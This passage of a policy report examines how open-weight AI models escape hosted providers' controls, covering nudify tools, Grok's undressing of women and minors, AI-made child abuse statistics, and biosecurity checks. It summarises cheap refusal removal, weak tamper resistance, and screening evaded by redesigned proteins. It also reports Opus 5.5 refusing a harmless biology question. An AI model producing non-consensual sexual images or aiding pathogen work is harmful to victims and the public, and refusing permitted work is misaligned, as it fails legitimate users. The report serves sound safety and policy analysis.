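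How much the head start achieved also depends on how many flaws remain, which seems to vary a lot. Curl's maintainers had little left to find after years of careful checking, but other software still had plenty of flaws. Le Fil IA reports that GitLab, whose software many companies use to store and manage their code, disclosed a flaw in October with the highest possible severity score. The flaw had been in the product since 2014. The PHP flaw behind the attack on 25 servers was about a decade old, according to Lake. Both flaws were still there six months after Project Glasswing began.

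Z.ai's own delay was much shorter, at two weeks. That may have been long enough for its partners to find some serious flaws, but it was hardly long enough for developers to fix them and cautious companies to install the fixes. Z.ai would have lost customers by waiting longer, and another open developer might have released a similar model first.

The next head start may already be ending. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, has said the company will probably have an open model to rival Fable by the end of 2026, which would be less than seven months after Anthropic launched Fable 5. The Chinese security company 360 Technology says it has built its own version of Mythos.

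## Sexual image abuse: apps, model sites and home computers

Sexual image abuse offers the longest record of what happens when users can bypass every hosted provider. People who want fake sexual pictures of somebody they know have had free image models since 2022, while hackers had no open model that could write exploits about as well as a restricted one until August 2026. A fake picture only has to look real enough to humiliate or blackmail the person in it, and a home computer can run models that do this.

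This abuse involves making realistic nude or sexual images of real people without their consent, usually from ordinary photographs. "Nudify" apps and websites automate this. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 victims. Politicians are targets too. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images online at the time. Many of the others appeared on pages that showed their portrait or biography next to a link to a nudify tool.

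### Models made to depict real people

A general image model is seldom trained on enough pictures of a private person to depict them. Users get around this with a LoRA, a small add-on file that adjusts the model to reproduce one face or body. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that a person can make one in 15 minutes with as few as 20 photographs and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who downloads a finished LoRA can skip this step.

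Hawkins and colleagues searched a large site for sharing image models and found 34,439 models that their makers had tagged as depicting a celebrity. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022, when the site opened, and the end of 2024. In December 2024 alone, people uploaded almost 2,400 more. They also looked more closely at two popular families of open image models, on this site and on Hugging Face. Of 2,083 versions made to depict real people, 96% depicted women. Some of these women were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

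These figures measure supply and are a poor guide to the number of offenders or victims. One person might download a model and never use it, while another might make thousands of images with it. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, so they had to judge each model's purpose from its tags and description. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had a more explicit one, but uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags because the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people. The count also omits models that people made at home and kept or shared privately.

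The same site enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors much better. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them, and the site had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. The makers of such models may have gone to more private places, where the researchers didn't look, but the site could evidently keep models out when it was determined to.

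### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, publishes the most detailed counts. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The material also shifted sharply towards video. According to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), the IWF found 13 AI-made videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

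| IWF count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-made images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,440 |
| Still images, by subtraction | About 7,000 | About 4,600 |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 |

If the two years' totals are comparable, the number of still images fell by about a third while videos went from almost nothing to more than two-fifths of the total. According to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026), 65% of the AI videos fell into the gravest category in UK law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI. The number of reports, in the last row of the table, comes from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). It rose much faster than the number of images, probably because one report can cover a single picture or a large collection.

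CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* covers a service that lets British children report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

The tools offenders used are harder to identify, because a finished picture seldom shows what made it. The IWF has found AI-made abuse material on companion-chatbot sites and in adverts on mainstream social media, so some of it involves companies that a regulator could pursue. Medeiros and colleagues also cite more than 30,000 reports to the American clearing house for such material in 2025, about users who tried to generate it from uploaded pictures or written prompts. A company can report only the attempts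 it can see, so these cases probably came from hosted tools. People who generate the material with models on their home computers don't appear in such figures, and they may well be the more committed offenders.

### Why people pay when the models are free

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, tested apps from Google's and Apple's stores on AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. Its report, *Broken Promises*, says that 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's could show the woman nude or in very little clothing. Some apps were in both stores, so the total was 64. The 64 apps had been downloaded 705 million times and had earned $117 million.

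Those totals greatly overstate how much of this business was abuse. Many of the apps were general face-swapping or video apps with weak filters, and the figures cover everything their users did. Revenue was about 17 cents per download, so most users probably paid nothing. Still, dozens of companies had found it worthwhile to offer something a person with a gaming computer can do at home for the price of the electricity.

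Cost is part of the explanation. One of the apps charged $119.99 a year, while the graphics card that Lee and colleagues priced costs nearly $3,400, enough for 28 years of that subscription. People who already own such a card would save money by using it instead, but they would have to install the software and learn to use it, while an app takes a minute. An app also works on a phone, which matters if many of the users are schoolchildren.

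The apps are also much easier to find. In a second investigation, published in April, the Tech Transparency Project searched both app stores for words such as "nudify" and tested the first ten results for each. *Dangerous by Design* found that about 40% of the apps could undress a woman in an image. Both stores ran adverts for such apps and suggested further search terms that led to more of them. Thirty-one of the apps were rated suitable for minors. Medeiros and colleagues found promoters on Reddit advertising and linking to 54 commercial nudify services. These businesses have to advertise to reach new customers, so gatekeepers can find them as easily as customers can.

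### How strong the taste for convenience is

People pay for convenience even on a site full of free models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines a feature of the model-sharing site that let users offer money for a picture or model, which suited people without the time or skill to make their own. Of 4,847 requests between October 2023 and January 2025, 323 asked for a real person's likeness. Only 24 of those included example images that the site had rated as adult, though the site's rules again gave people a reason to hide their purpose.

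AI Forensics tested demand more directly by publishing its own image-editing apps on Hugging Face, which hosts models and small apps that run them in a web browser. Of the requests these apps received, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, add that up to 4.5% of requests involved children. The people who sent the requests used a stranger's app even though they could have downloaded a model from the same site and run it unmonitored.

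The 73% figure doesn't show what people want from image editors in general. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse such requests, so people who want these pictures will tend to go wherever a tool accepts them. Some of them had probably moved from a stricter host to a looser one, which is the easiest of the three ways around a gatekeeper.

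A minority do take the harder route. Medeiros and colleagues compared Reddit with an anonymous message board between June and November 2025. The board's members discussed models and settings, and shared 156 add-on files depicting 141 famous women. They mentioned their favourite model 1,049 times, compared with 18 mentions on Reddit. Some members acted as teachers, writing guides and helping newcomers when something went wrong. The study links these teachers to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making images, although individuals are hard to follow because most posts on the board are anonymous.

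So the skilled minority matters more than its small size would imply. Its members make it easier for others to learn, and some make pictures on request for people who never do. The evidence that most offenders prefer convenience is good, but it comes from a time when convenient tools were plentiful, so it can't show how many would give up if those tools disappeared and how many would go to the message board for lessons. What happened when gatekeepers acted is better evidence of that.

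### Payment companies and the model-sharing site

In May 2025 the model-sharing site announced a ban on models that depict real people, after pressure from payment companies that didn't want to be associated with such material. These companies had almost no hold over the uploaders, who had received only about $1,500 in tips by the end of 2024 for all the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. They had more hold over the site, which needed to take payments from its customers.

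404 Media reports that the site deleted at least 50,000 models. Its users had organised on the chat service Discord to save copies. About 5,000 models, roughly a tenth of those deleted, reappeared on Hugging Face. The copies had names such as "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching for the woman's name. To find a copy, a user had to know about a separate website that matched deleted models to their copies.

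A tenth is the best displacement figure available, but it could be too low. The rescuers probably saved popular models first, they were still uploading when the article appeared, and there may have been more copies on other sites. The figure could also be too high, because a hidden copy will attract fewer users than one listed in a search engine. The ban also didn't affect files that people already had, as *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out, and by then they had downloaded such models about 15 million times.

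Another rough comparison, based on new models, suggests that open sharing has shrunk a great deal. At December 2024's rate, the site would have received about 13,000 new models of real people in the five and a half months that Medeiros and colleagues watched the message board. They found 156 there, about 1% as many. The true number shared by members must be higher, perhaps much higher, because they also used private messages and short-lived storage services. Medeiros and colleagues cite the ban as proof that a hosting service can act effectively.

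The ban looks more effective than the closure of the deepfake site discussed earlier, which mostly moved the activity elsewhere. People who view finished pictures can simply go to another site, but someone who wants a model of a particular woman has to find the right file, or collect photographs of her and train one. That is easy for the board's regulars and a nuisance for everyone else. However, nobody has measured whether people made fewer pictures after the ban, and it would have barely affected users of nudify apps, who upload a photograph and don't need such a model.

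How well a ban works also depends on the next gatekeeper. Before the ban, Hugging Face had far fewer of these models than the other site, 197 against 1,884 in the sample Hawkins and colleagues labelled. After the ban, it became the refuge for them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models a journalist had sent it and left others up. AI Forensics found signs of moderated output in only 3% of the apps it audited there, and seven of the nine most prominent image editors undressed a woman when asked plainly. Two days after that report, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face to ask what checks it made before such a tool became public.

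Moderating these apps requires more than a nudity filter, because people also make sexual pictures that harm nobody. Bouchaud and Faddoul explain that AI Forensics' prototype therefore checks whether the person in the original photograph is still recognisable in the result. Hugging Face could use such a test on the apps it runs, but not on downloaded files.

Gatekeepers may have a better chance with video. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that sexual AI videos come disproportionately from a few models, whose altered versions spread mostly through a few sites. If those sites stopped hosting them, newcomers would have trouble finding the files, at least until someone built another site.

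### What the app stores achieved

After the January investigation, Apple removed 27 of the 47 apps by the watchdog's count, and Google removed 31 of the 55. Both companies had approved the apps despite already having rules against them, and took up to 30% of users' in-app payments.

Some developers changed their apps to stay in the store. The maker of a clothes-fitting app had released a stricter Android version by the time he replied to the investigators. When the investigators retested two of the January apps in April, neither produced nudes any longer, though both still put women in bikinis. A general-purpose app with millions of ordinary users loses much less by improving its filter than by being removed. App stores therefore have the most power over companies that don't depend on abuse for their income.

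New or previously overlooked apps soon replaced the ones removed. The April searches found 18 offending apps in Apple's store and 20 in Google's, and Apple removed another 15 apps and Google another 7. We can't tell whether there were fewer such apps than in January, because the investigators searched differently. The download totals, 705 million in January and 483 million in April, aren't comparable either, because they cover different apps. No one checked whether users of the removed apps moved to websites, which don't need an app store's approval.

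If the app stores acted only when journalists sent them a list, they have made little effort. They could run the watchdog's test on every image editor before approving it. That would not deal with the websites, which depend on payment companies, search engines and advertising. Shultz and colleagues want legal duties for most of these businesses, as well as for the companies that host the sites and register their names. They also found 26 members of parliament whose names still appeared in search results for sites that had been taken down, so search engines were still publicising the material.

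### Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, is built into the social network X. In January 2026, users repeatedly had it alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear, and some of the pictures showed minors. That month, AI Forensics found that undressing people without their consent had become Grok's main use. British, European and Californian authorities opened investigations, and Indonesia became the first country to block the chatbot.

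By then, people had been able to make such pictures on their own computers for more than three years. Grok still probably drew in many people who would never have installed anything, because using it took almost no effort and didn't require finding an app. It also turned making a picture into an act of public harassment, because users could do it on the same network where the woman and her followers would see the result. Someone with a home computer still has to publish the picture after making it.

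Nobody has a count of these images across all tools, so some of Grok's may have replaced pictures that people would otherwise have made in an app. Even so, the episode is good evidence that a hosted provider's rules still matter when a free local tool exists. A provider with weak rules can add a lot of harm, so other providers' refusals must be preventing some.

The Grok case also shows how quickly a host can change course. The company first restricted Grok's image tool to paying subscribers, and then X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures to show people in revealing clothes. Apple also had some influence over Grok. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies behind this abuse, cites an NBC News report on a letter that said Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store.

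The repair was incomplete. Grok's own apps refused to undress anyone when the Tech Transparency Project tested them for its April report, but a Tokyo developer's app that sent users' pictures to Grok through the API produced a nude. The developer said he hadn't known Grok could do that, and tightened his settings. A host that filters its app but neglects its API leaves filtering to hundreds of small customers, and some of them won't do it.

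### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or any child abuse images (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a company may not offer a system intended to make such images. It also may not offer one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably makes them "without requiring significant technical modification". Users break the ban only if they set out to make such images.

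The second condition matters most because it covers general-purpose image editors, including many in the app stores. An app's maker can no longer avoid the ban by saying the app was meant for trying on clothes. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes from the ban realistic pictures in which intimate parts stay covered and nobody is engaged in sexual activity. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok showed women in bikinis, and those would still be legal under this rule.

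Open models are a harder case. Under the regulation, developers should fix ways around their safeguards, but only as far as is reasonable given how they released the system, with open-source release mentioned as an example. A developer that has published its weights can't do much about existing copies. How the rules apply may also depend heavily on what counts as a significant modification. A user can add a ready-made file to a model in a few clicks, and a court could rule either way on whether that counts. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

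As Stan reported in July, AI Forensics argued that the ban would miss the point, because the tools are hosted on Hugging Face and needn't be apps. This is partly right. A browser tool that undresses people in photos looks like an AI system no matter who runs it, so its maker should be covered. It is less clear whether Hugging Face would be responsible for the tool, and a model file on its own is even less like the finished products the lawmakers had in mind. Private use of such a file at home will mostly be a matter for criminal law, since the AI Act doesn't treat purely personal users as deployers.

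The fines will deter some companies much more than others. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies face the lower of the two. A nudify service with sales of €1 million a year would therefore risk at most €70,000, and only if the authorities could find its owner. Shultz and colleagues note that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. Apple, Google and the payment companies can cut such a service off from its customers without knowing who owns it, but the European ban does not require them to.

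## Biological weapons and the checks that do not depend on a hosted provider

Making a biological weapon takes living material, equipment and the skill to use them, whereas making a fake nude takes only a photograph and a computer. Even a model that answers every question about biological weapons leaves most of the work undone, so other gatekeepers can still hinder misuse after hosted providers lose control. Companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying what, and developers can try to build models that lack knowledge of the most dangerous parts of biology.

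Checks against biological weapons have to meet a higher standard than checks against image abuse. A check that stops nine out of ten harassers does most of what anyone could ask of it. Stopping the same share of people trying to start an epidemic reduces the risk by the same proportion, but the remaining risk may still be more than anyone should accept.

### What open models can do

In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the company trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web during training. For hacking, it trained the model on security puzzles. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated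 below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have added slightly to what was possible in biology. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

The design was good because it tested what an attacker could turn the model into rather than how it behaved at release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends the same approach. But the result applies to one model, and open models have improved a lot since then. A few weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had begun treating its best hosted systems as High in biology as a precaution, and it treated GPT-5.2 the same way that December. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI rates as similar to GPT-5.2 in overall ability. That rating doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 would reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology, but it does mean that nobody can still rely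 on the 2025 finding for reassurance.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. It answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI graded compliance and relevant detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer would also have counted against the safeguards. The American models had their providers' external filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only its training. The comparison fairly reflects what users meet in practice, but it doesn't show that Z.ai trained its model less carefully.

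SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, got a starker result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. SaferAI put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in biology and hacking. The two sets of tests don't necessarily conflict. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to develop exploits when nobody stated a bad purpose, and it may respond to biology requests the same way.

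An attacker would remove the model's refusals, but neither organisation did so before testing. CAISI calls its own results a lower bound for that reason. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed refusals from older Llama and Qwen models of many sizes and found that this uncovered more dangerous abilities as model size increased.

Open models also attract biologists whom hosted models turn away. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a harmless question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis, which Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four leading open models answered it. The molecular biologist who wrote the question scored the best answers at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Opus 5. One of those best answers, from DeepSeek's model, cost five cents. A refused biologist may therefore lose little by switching,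 though one question and one judge, who may have known which model wrote each answer, are too little evidence to determine which model knows more biology.

Many specialised biology tools never had safeguards against misuse. Besides chatbots, biologists use AI models trained on DNA or proteins, which can predict what a molecule does or propose a new one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. It rated 23% of the best-performing ones as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. So about one in seven of the best tools was both risky and open for anyone to alter. Most of these tools take some training to use, which hinders amateurs but not a biologist with bad intentions.

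### What novices manage with help

Test questions can only measure what a model knows. Human uplift trials, which compare people with and without AI, test more directly whether the model helps somebody do something they otherwise couldn't. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), these trials treat the difference between the two groups as the model's contribution.

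The largest laboratory trial so far ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt practical tasks like those virologists do, using either AI and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also consistent with no benefit.

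Those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. If AI had doubled the share who finished, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks, but it is weak evidence about smaller effects or the models of late 2026.

AI helps far more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The novices with AI also beat experts on most of the tests that had expert scores. Around 90% of them reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so bypassing hosted models may remove little protection.

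The gap between the two trials fits an old idea that knowing the steps isn't enough to make a weapon. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people pick up by doing it and rarely write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that building such weapons takes hands-on experience. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They argue that his success shows a motivated person with good instructions may need less experience than experts suppose. But he worked with chemicals, and living things are harder to keep viable. His case may also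 be unrepresentative, since we seldom hear about amateurs who gave up. Still, a model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong could provide some of the help that used to require a teacher.

Turner (2026), who spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, examines in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. It seems they could greatly understate or overstate that risk. A novice who fails in eight weeks might succeed in a year, and a test that a model passes may have little to do with what stops real attackers. Trained biologists are probably more worrying than novices, because they already have the tacit knowledge and could use AI to fill gaps outside their speciality. Hardly any public trials have tested them on practical work.

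### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Removing a model's refusals costs very little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten examples and less than $0.20 compromised a model's safety training. Toh and Jain cite another in which researchers removed the refusals from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for under $200. A safeguard has to be vastly harder to remove than these refusals were if it is to survive the release of a model's weights.

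One check is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) automatically removed documents about dangerous biology, then trained models of about seven billion weights from scratch on the remaining text. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training required. The resulting models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions about biological threats and about as well on everything else. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge, the safeguard withstood 10,000 steps of further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

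That many tokens is roughly the text of 2,000 books. An attacker would have to collect all of it, much of it technical, and know how to train a model on it. Someone who can do that may not need much help from the model. This is the best published result for a safeguard that needs no gatekeeper, and it matters that the attack tried to restore the knowledge rather than relying on a clever prompt.

However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt. A model that browses the web can also look up what was filtered out of its training data, and most people now use models that way. Filtering therefore protects best against hazards that are hard to find or hard to understand without background knowledge.

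Filtering training data also doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, and suggest that success depends on the details of how developers do it. Attempts are hard to compare because developers often don't publish how much text they removed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic within one or for a general habit such as rudeness. But filtering a whole field removes more harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, and *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless ones. This problem is worse for hacking, because defenders and attackers need nearly the same knowledge.

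Models trained directly on genetic data seem harder to protect. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of this kind, left out data on some dangerous pathogens. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that further training quickly restored the missing knowledge in some cases. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* adds that some of it may have been in the model's inner layers before that training. This is plausible because related organisms share much of their biology, so a model can infer some of the missing information from the data it was trained on.

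Another approach is to train a model to resist tampering. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues reported protection that lasted through hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Later that year, Qi and colleagues tested this method and a similar one and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. A defence trained against simulated attacks may have learned to stop only those attacks. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that an attacker could still undo existing protections in a few minutes with a few dozen examples. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a sceptical essay on open biological models, describes the field as a game of cat and mouse.

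The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, describes an early version of OpenAI's model that rarely refused requests about evading the checks on DNA orders when its external filters were off. SecureBio reported this weakness on 30 October, and OpenAI later supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of filters had refused them all along. If OpenAI had published the early version's weights, anyone could have kept using it.

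Even a perfect method would protect only the models whose developers use it. If nine developers filter their data well and a tenth publishes an equally capable model without filtering, anyone seeking knowledge about pathogens can download the tenth model, and the nine have prevented very little. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* makes the same point about refusals. It finds the best ones in a few closed models, where they offer little practical security if strong open models will answer anyway. Filtering has to happen before or during the main training, so a developer who skipped it can't easily add it later. This is a reason to agree on filtering early, and the Singapore Consensus calls managing open-weight risks an area of mutual interest between countries.

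### Checks on DNA orders

A laboratory that needs a particular piece of DNA can send the sequence to a synthesis company, which makes the DNA chemically and ships it. The laboratory doesn't have to obtain the organism the sequence came from, which is convenient for medical research. Synthesis companies are also natural gatekeepers, because many routes to a dangerous pathogen would involve such an order.

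A careful gene synthesis company confirms that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a reason to want the material, and compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, a biologist reviews the order and may ask questions or refuse it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, commits its members to both checks and estimates that they have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

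A DNA company has an advantage over a chatbot in screening for misuse because it knows exactly what it is about to make, where it will send it and who is paying, while a chatbot has to infer a user's intent from a few sentences. Few people have a legitimate use for the most dangerous sequences, and most of them work at institutions that can vouch for them. False alarms like those that drove biologists away from Fable 5 should therefore be easier to resolve here with an email.

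These checks still have gaps. Companies outside the consortium may check less or not at all, and checking adds a cost that cheaper competitors avoid. In 2023, researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of a historical pandemic virus with 38 companies, and 36 of them filled the orders. A recipient would still have needed a lot of skill to use the pieces. But Kraakman's condition about alternatives fails here much as it does with AI models, because a customer refused by one company can try another.

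AI can also help people evade the checks. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open tools to redesign harmful proteins so that their sequences no longer resembled the originals. The companies' screening software missed many of the new versions. The researchers told the software's makers before publishing, and an update raised detection to about 97% of the versions most likely to work, though nobody had made the proteins to test whether they did. The companies could install the update because they run the software themselves.

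If open models let more people attempt an attack, screening has to stop a larger share of them to compensate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year could design and attempt an attack, and that screening stops 80% of them, so two get past. If open models double the number of capable people to 20, four get past unless screening improves to 90%. The share that screening misses has to halve each time the number of capable people doubles, and the last few percentage points are usually the hardest to gain.

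Governments could close some of the gaps by making screening compulsory. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which researchers with federal money would buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law. A law that covers every seller would achieve much more than a condition on federal money, which does little about buyers who spend their own. Nonprofits already offer free screening software to companies that object to the cost.

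Screening also can't help with a pathogen that somebody takes from nature or steals from a laboratory, and it doesn't stop anyone from learning or planning. It comes only after an attacker has overcome most of the other obstacles.

### When the laboratory makes its own DNA

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so its owner no longer sends orders that an outside company could check. This is similar to how people who run open-weight models themselves bypass the checks of a hosted provider. Most benchtop synthesizers have made only short pieces of DNA, which take further skill to join. Carter, Yassif and Isaac (2023), in a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, expected machines that make much longer pieces within two to five years.

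The game of suppliers and middlemen describes the incentives fairly well. A busy laboratory will buy a machine when it costs less than years of orders or saves days of waiting. As with open models, customers with legitimate reasons like these will fund a product that a few buyers misuse.

Defenders have some advantages, though, because a synthesizer can't be copied like software. Each machine has to be manufactured, sold and kept supplied with chemicals and parts, and Carter and colleagues recommend checks at each of these points. The manufacturer can investigate the buyer before delivery, and the machine can compare each sequence with a database before making anything. If the machine has to connect to the manufacturer for this comparison, the database stays current and the manufacturer has a record.

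An owner can try to disable the machine's check, but must do so without breaking expensive equipment and will still need supplies afterwards. Second-hand sales are a weaker point because a manufacturer that vetted the first buyer may never learn about the next one. Rules on resale and supplies would be easy to write now, while there are few manufacturers and machines.

### The case for keeping frontier weights private

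Screening can replace only part of what a hosted provider does, so some people would rather stop developers from publishing the most capable models. Toh and Jain's MAIAM proposal sorts AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use and download models built for learning. Users of exploratory models, which are meant for research and business, would face more identity checks as the models became more capable. Frontier systems would be hosted and not downloadable, and only vetted organisations could use them.

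A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves and how safely its developer has shown it to behave. A high rating on any one of these is enough to put it in a higher tier. Toh and Jain would have national AI safety institutes, not developers, assign the tiers. A model whose safeguards don't survive hostile fine-tuning would get the narrowest access its tier allows or move provisionally to a higher tier. Today, that rule would affect practically every open model.

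The case for hosted models over open-weight ones rests on the limits of evaluation. A laboratory tests one set of weights, but people then retrain them, merge them with others and connect them to tools, and none of the resulting versions has passed a test. With a hosted model, what people use is at least close to what the evaluators tested, and the company can withdraw it if they were wrong. This argument is strongest for biology, where the harm from a mistake might be both enormous and permanent.

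The proposal needs nearly every country to join. An American ban wouldn't have applied to GLM-5.3, and most of the best open models are Chinese. In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, Sophie considers what the United States could do if Chinese open models could help rogue actors build biological weapons. Most of the measures she considers would apply only if the government first found the risk unacceptable, and she hopes better safeguards will make them unnecessary. A ban by one country could still delay the worst case if its developers would otherwise be the first to publish a dangerous model, and it would give other governments a policy to copy. But it would also deprive that country's universities and small companies of the private, adaptable models that Toh and Jain want to preserve in the lower tiers.

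### The case that restriction backfires

Gomes argues that restricting open models may make the world less safe unless people have a supervised alternative. Most countries can't train a frontier model, and many have no data centres with suitable chips. Open weights are their best chance of having AI that doesn't depend on a foreign company. If rich countries restrict them, he expects demand to move to unsupervised models, smuggled hardware and providers beyond the reach of Western law, where regulators would see less than they do now.

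His evidence for this displacement is real but only partly relevant. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips, and 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders in a Gartner survey knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Office workers who break a rule to save time tell us little about would-be poisoners, but they do show that banning something useful creates a large group of people who know how to get around the ban. Criminals can learn from them, as they did from hobbyists who ran models at home.

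Gomes also points out that some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and that customers can use it to strip the safeguards from hosted models. Toh and Jain are more convincing when they reply that a provider can notice such an attempt and close the account.

Gomes would replace restriction with checks built into the chips. A chip could confirm what kind of job it was running, and an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency could verify the results. These checks might one day catch someone retraining a large model on thousands of chips. They would do little against a small model on an old laptop, and replacing the chips people already own would take many years. They also raise worries about surveillance, which Gomes acknowledges.

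*Beyond the Binary* seeks a middle way, in which developers may release a model more openly the better they have shown that it is safe. For frontier models, this is close to MAIAM in practice, because no one can yet show that a strong model's safeguards will last.

### Judging a release by what it adds

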